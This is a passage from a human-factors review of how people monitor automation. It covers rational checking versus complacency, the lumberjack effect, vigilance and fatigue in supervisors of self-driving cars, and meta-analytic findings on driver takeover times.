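The psychologist Neville Moray objected that these experiments do not establish complacency. Looking at one instrument takes time from the others, so a sensible operator looks less often at instruments that rarely show anything wrong, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a similar idea in engineering models of monitoring, in which the chance that people look at a piece of information depends on its expected value and the effort needed to get it.

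A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Let *a* be the cost of one check, λ the number of failures per hour, and *b* the damage per hour while a failure goes unnoticed. An operator who checks every *t* hours then has an average hourly cost of:

a/t + λbt/2

The first term is the cost of checking. The second is the expected damage, because a failure lasts on average for half an interval before the next check. The total is lowest when:

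t = √(2a/λb)

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, so an operator who should have checked every 10 seconds should now check every 100. If a fault can be corrected only within its first 20 seconds, the operator would always have caught it in time on the old schedule, but on the new one will miss four such faults in five without being complacent.

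The formula assumes that damage builds up gradually. If a single missed fault can kill someone within seconds, as on a road, frequent checks remain worthwhile at much lower failure rates. The result also depends on whose losses the formula counts. A safety driver who glances at a phone gets all the benefit but shares the risk with pedestrians, so a glance that is reasonable for the driver's own purposes can still be complacent by the company's or the public's standard.

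To answer Moray, a study has to measure how often people check the automation and compare this with how often they should. The comparison requires a known failure rate, some way for participants to learn it, and a stated penalty for each miss and for neglecting the other tasks. Detection rates alone are not enough, because two people with the same checking schedule can catch different numbers of failures by chance.

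Moray's argument does not easily explain the 1993 result, since failures were about equally common under constant and variable automation. A defender of rational checking could reply that people have more to learn from checking a system whose reliability keeps changing. The participants with constant automation may have correctly concluded that they had nothing new to learn about its reliability. But they still had to catch its failures, and they missed two-thirds of them.

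### Where people look

Eye-tracking can supply part of what Moray asked for, because it records how often a person looks at the automated display. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this evidence includes an experiment that Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2005, in which air traffic controllers used an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar display less often. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency comes from how people divide their attention between automated and manual tasks, which fits the finding that people detect failures well when monitoring is their only task.

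These records show where people looked, but only a calculation like the one above can establish that they should have looked elsewhere. People can also look at a display without taking it in. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, close to the manual task, and people still missed failures. A low rate of looking is therefore better evidence of poor monitoring than a high rate is of good monitoring.

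*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, but that the literature as a whole is mixed.

A study of railway signallers complicates the link between reliability and monitoring. *Understanding Is Key* describes how the signallers were observed at work and answered a questionnaire about their automated system. Those who intervened less differed from the others mainly in how well they understood the automation, and less in how reliable or competent they thought it was. Signallers with more understanding of the system and more faith in it were also more willing to leave it running unmonitored. Their trust may be justified, since someone who knows what a system can do also knows when it needs no watching. But the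 study observed normal operations, so it could not establish whether these signallers would have missed a failure.

### More automation and worse recovery

The experiments so far mostly varied how reliably a machine did a fixed job. Another question is how much of the job it should do. An aid might highlight a patient's abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment by itself. The degree of automation rises with each of these steps, and also when the machine is given more authority within a step.

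Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which covered 18 studies and found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it after the automation fails. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
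|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is around, what it means and what will happen next. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each study, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and the correlations compare these rankings. A correlation of +1 would therefore mean that every increase in automation came with better performance, but the correlations do not measure how much better or worse people did.

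The benefit of more automation is better established than the harm. Of the nine studies that measured performance after a failure, five found that it was worse with more automation, three found almost no relation and one found that it was better. Fourteen of the 18 studies tested students.

The harm seemed greatest when designers moved from automation that gathers or interprets information to automation that chooses what to do. Six studies made this comparison, but only two measured performance after a failure. The reported correlation of −0.90 between automation and that performance comes from those two. Both were by Manzey's group in Berlin, and Manzey and Onnasch co-wrote both studies and the meta-analysis. The result makes sense, since a person who still chooses the actions has a reason to keep up with events, but other researchers need to confirm it.

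*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some support. With partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The task measured how well they kept watch, but not how they recovered from a failure.

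Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

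Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, which didn't close, while the computer support kept working. Working support may well help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the measure of situation awareness captured whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop were consistent with the lumberjack effect.

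The first objection matters most here, because a passive monitor has to catch failures of the automation itself. The nuclear experiment cannot show whether more automation makes that harder. But Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis had few studies with real operators, and that whether it applies to complex workplaces is an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so researchers cannot use experiments on simple systems to predict how people will perform in a complex one. If they are right, more laboratory studies with students would not help much.

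Operators can also lose manual skill when a machine does their work. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people who take back control may have weakened skills and be unprepared for the job. Skill loss affects the last step in the catch probability, acting in time, and can happen even to someone who notices every failure. The loss takes years, so an experiment that lasts a few hours cannot measure it.

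### As failures become rarer

If people check a system less as its record improves, they may become less likely to catch any one failure as failures become rarer. Rarity also makes people more cautious about reporting what they see, as Baddeley and Colquhoun found with their rows of discs. People won't necessarily miss more failures in total, because a more reliable system also has fewer for them to miss.

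Experiments support the claim only over a narrow range. The 1993 study compared systems that corrected 56 and 88 per cent of faults, and other studies used a single failure in one half-hour session or across three sessions. The percentages are hard to compare with real equipment because they don't account for how often faults occur. A system that corrected 99 per cent of faults would fail about once an hour at the 1993 simulation's rate of 96 faults an hour, but only about once in 100 days if there were one fault a day.

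*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of an error and trust the system too much. Even an experiment with one failure every ten hours would have failures a million times more often. No laboratory can measure how people perform at one failure in 10 million hours, so any figure for that rate is an extrapolation. The chance that an operator catches a failure cannot keep falling at the same pace as failures become rarer, because it cannot go below zero, and nobody knows where it levels off.

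A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about one chance in 500 of meeting a failure that occurs once in 10 million hours. Further improvements in reliability would hardly change what that pilot experiences, so they might not change how often the pilot checks the automation. Training could matter more, because a simulator can present failures that a pilot would otherwise never see. None of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis gave participants practice with automation failures beforehand, so their results may exaggerate how badly a trained crew would do.

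## Hazard detection and fatigue in drivers who only watch

A driver can miss a hazard without being complacent. In many experiments on complacency, other tasks gave people a reason to look away from the automation. Drivers have also missed hazards in experiments where they had nothing to do except watch the road.

### Looking for badly stopped cars

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), asked people to watch the road for 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. The car passed others stopped at junctions. Most were safely positioned, but some stuck out into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these, so the driver had to press a button to report each one. Over the drive, detections fell steeply and responses slowed. Drivers also found the task demanding and stressful.

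The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, to find out whether having more to watch makes performance worse. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight road in fog. Each stopped car came into view 53 metres ahead and disappeared a third of a second later. The dangerous ones stuck out by 38 centimetres. Half the drivers met a stopped car every two seconds and the others every four. Within each group, half the drivers knew that the cars would alternate between the left and right sides of the road, and the rest could not predict the side.

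Drivers detected more hazards when the cars came less often and when they knew which side to check. According to a Rice University news release, accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent during the drive, and the success rate was at best close to 88 per cent even in the first ten minutes. Drivers did better in those ten minutes than in any later period, and the later periods did not differ reliably from one another. Greenlee told radio station KTTZ that detection had dropped by 10 to 40 per cent across this line of research, depending on how hard the task was.

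The researchers concluded that watching had overloaded the drivers. However, the resource-depletion account predicts that performance will fall faster when drivers have more to watch, and in this study having more to watch lowered performance throughout the drive without making it fall significantly faster. Performance fell most for drivers with frequent cars on unpredictable sides and least for those with infrequent cars on predictable sides, but with only 15 people in each group, this difference could have been due to chance.

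The drivers may also have become more cautious about reporting hazards. In the practice drive, 10 per cent of the stopped cars were dangerous, compared with about 5 per cent in the main drive, so people may have started the main drive expecting too many hazards. False alarms fell along with detections, which fits this explanation. The researchers replied that sensitivity also fell, but they measured it with A′, which can fall when people have only become more cautious.

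A later experiment makes caution a less likely explanation. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, gave people the same kind of task while they drove manually or with partial automation. Performance did not change over time in manual driving. With partial automation, drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and raised more false alarms, whereas greater caution should have reduced false alarms. The comparison also suggests that time on the road alone doesn't explain the decline.

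Hazards in the 60-driver experiment came every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the group, which is far more often than failures occur in a real car. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 studies, cites an analysis of a partially automated car that needed its driver to act only every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, so the simulated hazards were between 120 and 400 times as frequent. People tend to miss more signals when signals are rare, which suggests that real drivers might do worse. But a car blocking a real lane is usually easier to detect, because it stays in view for longer than a third of a second and the driver does not have to judge a difference of 38 centimetres through fog.

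### Active, passive and sleep-related fatigue

The drivers in the 60-driver experiment rated their workload as high, but McWilliams and Ward report that people often rate their workload as lower after partially automated driving than after driving by hand. The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Someone who must judge a stopped car every two to four seconds is busy, while someone whose car follows a lorry along an empty motorway has almost nothing to do. Both may perform worse after half an hour, but probably for different reasons.

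*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of fatigue by their causes. The examples and remedies in the table follow from those causes.

| Kind of fatigue | Cause | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Long mental effort | Judging stopped cars in fog | A rest from the task |
| Passive | Too little stimulation | Watching an empty motorway | Something to do |
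| Sleep-related | Time awake and the body clock | Starting work at four in the morning after a short night | Sleep |

Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues report in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* that active fatigue is the most common kind in manual driving. Automation removes much of the work that causes it but makes passive fatigue more likely. A well-rested driver can have passive fatigue at mid-morning, so an employer will not prevent it by limiting working hours and checking how much people have slept.

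The three kinds often occur together. For example, a monotonous drive is harder to endure at night. Chong and Baldwin also describe "local sleep", in which part of the brain briefly shows the slow electrical waves of deep sleep while the rest stays awake. A driver may therefore be partly asleep with their eyes open. Local sleep becomes more common the longer a person has been awake, and in brain regions that have been used heavily. Researchers have recorded these waves in people who had controlled a driving simulator for a long time, and those who showed them performed worse.

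### Slower responses during automated driving

In one experiment in McWilliams and Ward's review, 168 participants drove by hand or with automation for 10 or 30 minutes before a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of them. Those using automation responded more slowly. In another experiment, with 184 participants, some people could choose to use automation and others had to drive by hand. Engagement declined more during the drive in the group with automation, and that group responded more slowly in an emergency, although both groups rated their workload about the same.

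McWilliams and Ward treat such differences as evidence of a vigilance decrement. The differences could also arise because even a fully alert driver needs longer to brake when their feet are away from the pedals. Comparing early and late responses in the same automated drive is a better test of fatigue. The review cites three studies in which responses slowed as the drive went on.

Studies on real roads have found similar effects. In an hour-long study, 22 drivers on a motorway pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving by hand, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a similar task in four cars and found that performance declined more steeply with partial automation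 than in manual driving. However, a driver could become slower to respond to a vibration and still notice a road hazard, such as a car braking ahead.

Doing even a small share of the driving may help keep people ready. McWilliams and Ward describe a simulator study in which 36 people responded faster in critical events when the car controlled only its speed or only its steering than when it controlled both. The drive lasted 15 minutes, so the difference may have come more from having a hand or foot in use than from fatigue.

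### How soon drivers become drowsy

In one simulator study of conditional automation, most participants reported a high level of drowsiness in less than 15 minutes, and they later steered less steadily after a takeover request. Eye measurements showed no significant signs of fatigue during that time, so a camera might not have detected the problem as early as the drivers did. Favaro and colleagues, by contrast, warn that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy. Some people may notice their drowsiness early and others late, or drowsiness and poor vigilance may not always develop together.

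Körber, Cingel and colleagues also found signs of passive fatigue in a longer experiment, reported in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015). Twenty people monitored a partially automated car in a simulator for about 42 minutes. According to Chong and Baldwin, the participants' pupils steadily shrank, and they reported more mind wandering at the end. They also tended to respond more slowly to tones. Smaller pupils suggest lower arousal, but Martin and colleagues did not find a consistent relation between pupil size before a signal and performance.

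A non-driving task can reduce signs of fatigue. McWilliams and Ward describe a simulator experiment with 66 people and a 50-minute drive. The proportion of time that drivers had their eyes closed increased during automated driving. Drivers also blinked more often and for longer when they were only monitoring than when they were answering trivia questions. The stimulation from the quiz apparently kept them more alert.

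A quiz might make a Level 3 driver safer, because that driver mainly needs to stay awake for a takeover request. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, and reading questions takes their eyes off it. Listening to questions would leave the driver's eyes free but would still take some attention.

Neither of these experiments included a manual drive, so they cannot establish how much sooner people become drowsy with automation. In the motorway study with the vibrating device, drivers' heart rates were lower with partial automation than in manual driving. In a simulator study of 20 people, the brain's electrical response to tones was also weaker with automation. Both results suggest that automated driving is less stimulating, but a slower heart rate or a weaker response to tones does not mean that a person is about to fall asleep.

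### Waking up to take over

A driver who falls asleep may be unfit to drive on waking because of sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow sleep. It is usually worst in the first few minutes and fades over the next half-hour or so, though it can last longer, especially after waking from deep sleep. A short nap can make a driver more alert later in the journey but less able to act just after waking.

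Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, makes napping a poor way for a human backup to recover from fatigue. If an alarm wakes a driver ten seconds before the automation reaches its limit, the driver has to understand the scene and act when the grogginess is strongest. A louder alarm would wake the driver more reliably but would not remove the grogginess. Level 2 and Level 3 drivers therefore cannot safely sleep.

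A person in a Level 4 car could sleep, but they would need to wake well before the motorway exit if they planned to drive by hand after it. The car would also need somewhere safe to stop if they were not ready in time.

### Experiments that found no decline

Detection does not always decline during an automated drive. McWilliams and Ward describe a study in which 22 people watched for red cars during a 40-minute simulated drive and responded about as quickly at the end as at the beginning. In another, 25 people looked for a particular billboard during a ten-minute drive, and their responses slowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. When drivers have to respond to one of two tones and ignore the other, their responses do not consistently slow either.

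Some of these experiments may have been too short or too small to detect a decline. In a pilot study, nine people listened for high-pitched tones during four five-minute drives, and the researchers found no vigilance decrement with or without automation. In a group that small, a few inattentive or unusually alert people can change the average. The ten-minute drive with the billboard may also have ended before the decline was complete. A simulator study of 30 people found no significant difference between automated and manual driving, but each drive had only two emergencies, so a real difference could easily have been missed.

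McWilliams and Ward suggest that the detection task itself may keep drivers alert. Someone who has to respond to frequent tones is no longer just watching, and the extra work may prevent passive fatigue. This could also explain why the studies with red cars and billboards found signs of declining vigilance on other measures but not in the detection task.

Frequent events can't be the whole explanation, because the drivers in Greenlee and his colleagues' study had even more to judge and still got worse. But their task was much harder. A red car is easy to recognise and may stay in view for several seconds, so a driver who looks away briefly can still find it, whereas a driver who looked away for half a second in the fog could miss a stopped car. Drivers in the red-car task may therefore have had lapses that didn't show up in their results but would have in the harder task.

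Scene realism matters less than some researchers had thought. In 2014 Szalma and colleagues found no decline in detection when they moved people's viewpoint through a realistic three-dimensional environment, and they argued that vigilance decrements often come from the artificial displays used in laboratories. Greenlee's drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene, but their performance declined.

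Cabrall and colleagues (2016) offer a broader reason for the disagreement. They found little overlap between the tasks in classic vigilance experiments and those in published studies of vigilance in driving. They also found that researchers gave drivers very different instructions and conditions in simulators than on real roads. A driver can be slow to press a button in response to a vibration but quick to brake for a lorry, and researchers might describe both as measures of vigilance.

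### Failures without a warning

A driver who is awake and watching still has to recognise a silent failure. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, put 30 people in a moving simulator in which the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. At certain points the automation switched off without a takeover request and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, making the car drift very slightly. The dashboard display changed to show that the automation was off but gave no alarm.

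Each person did two automated drives of about 12 minutes, with six failures in each. In one drive they read out words on roadside signs, which made them keep looking at the road. In the other they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. In the ten seconds before a failure, 75 per cent of their eye fixations were on the road ahead in the drive without the arrow task, compared with 34 per cent in the drive with it.

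The drivers eventually took control after all 360 failures. According to the paper's abstract and conclusions, they took longer when they had the arrows task. The results section gives average times of 1.49 seconds with the arrows and 2.18 seconds without, so the two figures are probably swapped there.

In 50 of the 356 failures with usable data, drivers did not take control soon enough to stop the centre of the car from crossing into another lane. This happened in about one failure in five with the arrows task (35 cases) and one in twelve without it (15 cases). The arrows task probably explains the difference, but drivers who were mostly looking at the road also left their lane.

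Reacting quickly did not always keep drivers in their lane. They reacted faster on curves than on straight roads, averaging 1.52 seconds compared with 2.41, because the car visibly stopped following the road. Yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on curves, where drivers had less room to correct the error.

Real drivers would probably miss more failures or respond later than the participants, who knew that the automation would fail and saw it do so every one to three minutes. The participants also got quicker with practice, and their average response time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure in a set of three to 1.57 seconds at the last. However, Louw and colleagues point out that real danger might make people more attentive than a simulator can. Drivers whose cars require them to keep their hands on the wheel might also feel a small steering error sooner.

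### Seeing the obstacle and still crashing

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), tested drivers who had much less reason to expect a failure. In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The automation would not avoid it, so the driver had to brake or steer.

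The car reminded drivers to supervise, and the reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told them explicitly what the automation could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a group of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 18 and 39 per cent.

These drivers were looking in the right place but did not expect to have to act. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it would do. In terms of the catch probability, the drivers failed at the second step, because they could see the object but did not understand that the car would not respond to it. The Chinese safety driver had described the same problem, knowing about low objects but finding that knowledge hard to use.

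A car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres a second, towards a stationary vehicle has to start braking about 67 metres away if it brakes gently, as it normally does, at 3 metres per second squared. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, can begin as late as 25 metres away. A driver who expects the car to brake has no sign of trouble until it passes the 67-metre point without slowing. That leaves 42 metres, or about two seconds, to realise that the car isn't braking and press the brake fully. A driver who is ready to act from the start can use all the time after the vehicle comes into view.

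Waiting may seem sensible to a driver whose car has handled every situation for half an hour. That record is good evidence that the car will handle the next one, and braking unnecessarily could cause a rear-end collision. The instructions said that the automation had limits, but the driver had to decide whether it could handle this object.

Some of the crashes may have other explanations. People sometimes choose to drive over a rubbish bag because swerving seems more dangerous, and participants on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them hit anything that could hurt them. These possibilities make it hard to apply the 28 per cent figure to public roads, but they don't change the finding that a driver can look straight at an obstacle and fail to avoid it.

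The drivers who crashed had also behaved differently before they had to react. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used recordings of the whole drive from 54 of the participants to develop an algorithm that could predict who would crash. It linked three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared to a greater risk of crashing, but the algorithm would need testing on other people.

An experiment with simpler demands gave a more encouraging result. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had people do visual tasks of different lengths in a stationary car, then projected a road scene in front of them and had them press a button if it contained a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they responded.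 People apparently notice an obvious danger straight ahead even after a long distraction.

That result is consistent with the crashes on the test track. Glaser and colleagues asked people to identify a hazard, and pressing the button was always the right response to one. On the track, drivers also had to decide whether the car would handle the hazard itself. Directing a driver's eyes to an obstacle may help someone who has been looking elsewhere, but a driver already looking at it needs to know that the car will not brake.

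## Takeover time

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request or critical event to the driver's first intervention. It matters for the last step in the catch probability, which is acting in time. Researchers have measured it in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators.

### From the request to the first movement

Suppose a driver is reading a magazine when the car sounds a takeover request. The driver must hear the sound, look up, work out what is happening and choose whether to brake or steer. The driver must also put down the magazine and move hands and feet to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes these stages and the points at which researchers can time them.

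| Stage | What researchers can time |
|---|---|
| Perceive the request | When the eyes first react |
| Look up | When the eyes reach the road |
| Understand the scene | Nothing directly |
| Choose a response | Nothing directly |
| Move hands and feet to the controls | When the hands reach the wheel |
| Act | The first intervention, which ends the takeover time |

Takeover time covers the whole sequence but does not show how long each stage took or whether the driver understood the scene before acting. The stages can also overlap. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues review an experiment in which people playing Tetris on a mounted tablet looked at the road about two seconds later than people listening to an audiobook. The two groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched off the automation.

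Researchers also disagree about what counts as the first intervention. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that some studies measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others measure until the driver makes a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent, which would give the same driver a longer time.

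Deciding when to start measuring takeover time can be hard. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that Level 2 drivers often intervene without any request. The study therefore recorded when the automation switched off and how long before that the driver had first acted, which is a different quantity from takeover time.

### What 129 studies found

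Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which a countdown gave drivers 60 seconds' notice.

The 520 averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This is the spread between conditions, not between drivers, because averaging removes the differences among the people in each condition.

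To find out what makes takeovers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, so that the participants, simulator and scenario were as similar as possible.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
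| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
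| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |

All effects based on six or more studies were statistically significant. The test Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result with five or fewer studies, so the other effects are less certain, even where they are large.

Drivers took over faster with a takeover request than without one when researchers tested both conditions in the same study. Across different studies, however, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). This comparison can be misleading because studies without a request more often used partial automation, so their drivers were more likely to be watching the road already.

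Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, so the synthesis mostly describes how people respond to announced failures. It also provides little information about people who never responded, because the original studies left them out of their averages.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

Drivers with a longer time budget can still respond as quickly, but they take longer to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Summala's distinction, from research on braking, between how fast drivers can act and how fast they want to. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. An average takeover time therefore reflects both ability and motivation, so the 20-second average after the 60-second countdown is weak evidence that anyone needed 20 seconds.

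When people get more warning, they use only part of the extra time. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), earlier meta-analyses found that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. Liang and colleagues list results from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues tested four time budgets at 60 kilometres per hour. The last column subtracts the average takeover time from the budget.

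| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left after the first intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given 15 seconds' warning took about a second longer to intervene than drivers given three seconds, but they then had 11 more seconds to steer or brake. A car maker could shorten takeover times by warning drivers later, but this would make takeovers more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a low average takeover time need not be a design target, and that longer-range sensors would help more.

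### Full hands and busy eyes

Holding something delays drivers' takeovers more consistently than any other activity while the car drives. In one on-road experiment in the review by Jarosch and colleagues, drivers reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 3.5 seconds for drivers playing Tetris on a mounted screen. Drivers who had to turn around and search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds to take over. None of these situations was urgent.

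The delay depends on what the driver has to do next. Zeeb and colleagues had people read an article on a handheld or mounted device. Holding the device added about half a second when they had to steer (2.8 seconds compared with 2.25) but only 0.2 seconds when they had to brake. In another experiment, people who had to pull their hands out of a bag were about 0.7 seconds slower to change lanes, but no slower to stop behind a broken-down vehicle, since drivers can brake with their hands full.

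In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all 520 averages, a handheld device lengthens takeover time by 26 per cent. That would add 0.56 seconds to a takeover time of 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation, and about 0.9 seconds to one of 3.43 seconds when there is no urgency. Jarosch and colleagues also conclude that these delays shrink when drivers have less time.

*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) combined only experiments with conditional (Level 3) automation. Drivers took over 0.66 standard deviations of takeover time later when they did an active task instead of monitoring, 0.63 later when they had to put something away, and 0.33 later when their task was visual instead of non-visual. If individual times had a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, these delays would be about 1.0, 0.9 and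 0.5 seconds. Experiments in which people only monitor the car will therefore underestimate how long Level 3 drivers need to take over.

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result from 42 papers. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it further. The review tested seven factors, and most of the others had no significant effect across scenarios.

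The effect of mental effort alone is less consistent. In some experiments it delayed drivers or impaired their control, but in another, drivers on the phone braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that a demanding task can either keep drivers from understanding what is happening on the road or make them more alert.

Motivation also affects takeover. Wandtner and colleagues paid drivers for every text they finished on a mounted tablet, and issued each takeover request when only a few characters remained. Drivers continued about 70 per cent of the texts and took over with one hand on the wheel. Jarosch and colleagues report that drivers respond faster when the screen goes blank as the request is issued, which removes the temptation to continue.

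Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the delay in one respect, because experimenters usually assign them. In a critical situation, people who had chosen their own task took over in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds for people assigned the same type of task.

### Warnings, practice and age

People who are absorbed in a visual task can miss a takeover request that is only visual. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which late detection of such requests raised the 95th percentile of response times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. Sound and vibration avoid this problem because they do not depend on where the driver is looking. Indicating the hazard's location in the request had almost no effect on average takeover time in the synthesis by Zhang and colleagues, although it might help drivers understand the scene.

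Practice makes a larger difference. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore probably understates how long people need when a request surprises them for the first time. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car may go weeks between requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers, but the second takeover in these studies came in the same drive or in a second drive of the same experiment, so the results don't show whether practice still helps months later.

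Age has no consistent effect on takeover time. The synthesis included six studies that compared age groups, and in most of them the groups were decades apart, with average ages of 20 and 70, for example. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments with opposite results. In Körber and colleagues' experiment, older drivers took 2.41 seconds and younger drivers 2.58 when traffic was light and they had no other task. In Li and colleagues' experiment, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61 when they were reading and had plenty of time to take over.

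Studies have found no consistent difference in takeover time between older and younger drivers, even though older people have slower reflexes on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait, or may get less absorbed in other tasks. The results give employers little reason to reject older applicants over takeover speed, but they may not apply to drivers over 80, whom researchers have seldom tested.

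### The slowest drivers

An average takeover time can look safe even if some drivers respond far too late. Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people took over from a simulated car at 70 miles per hour. The median time was 4.6 seconds without another task and 6.1 seconds for people reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. There was no emergency, so some of the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to rush.

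Most people's takeover times are typically fairly close together, with a long tail of slow responses. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve, has a similar tail. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. These figures are invented, but in Körber and colleagues' experiment the group means ranged from 2.4 to 3.7 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 seconds.

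| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 s | 97 m |
| Mean | 3.0 s | 108 m |
| 95th percentile | 5.8 s | 211 m |
| 99th percentile | 8.1 s | about 290 m |

With a time budget of seven seconds, about 2 per cent of these drivers would not have touched the controls when the budget ran out. Hard braking from 130 kilometres per hour, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 81 metres, so a driver approaching a stationary lorry would have to start braking within 4.7 seconds of the request. About 11 per cent of the drivers in the example would start later than that and be unable to stop in time. They could still steer round the lorry if the next lane were free, and seeing it might make them react faster than the example assumes.

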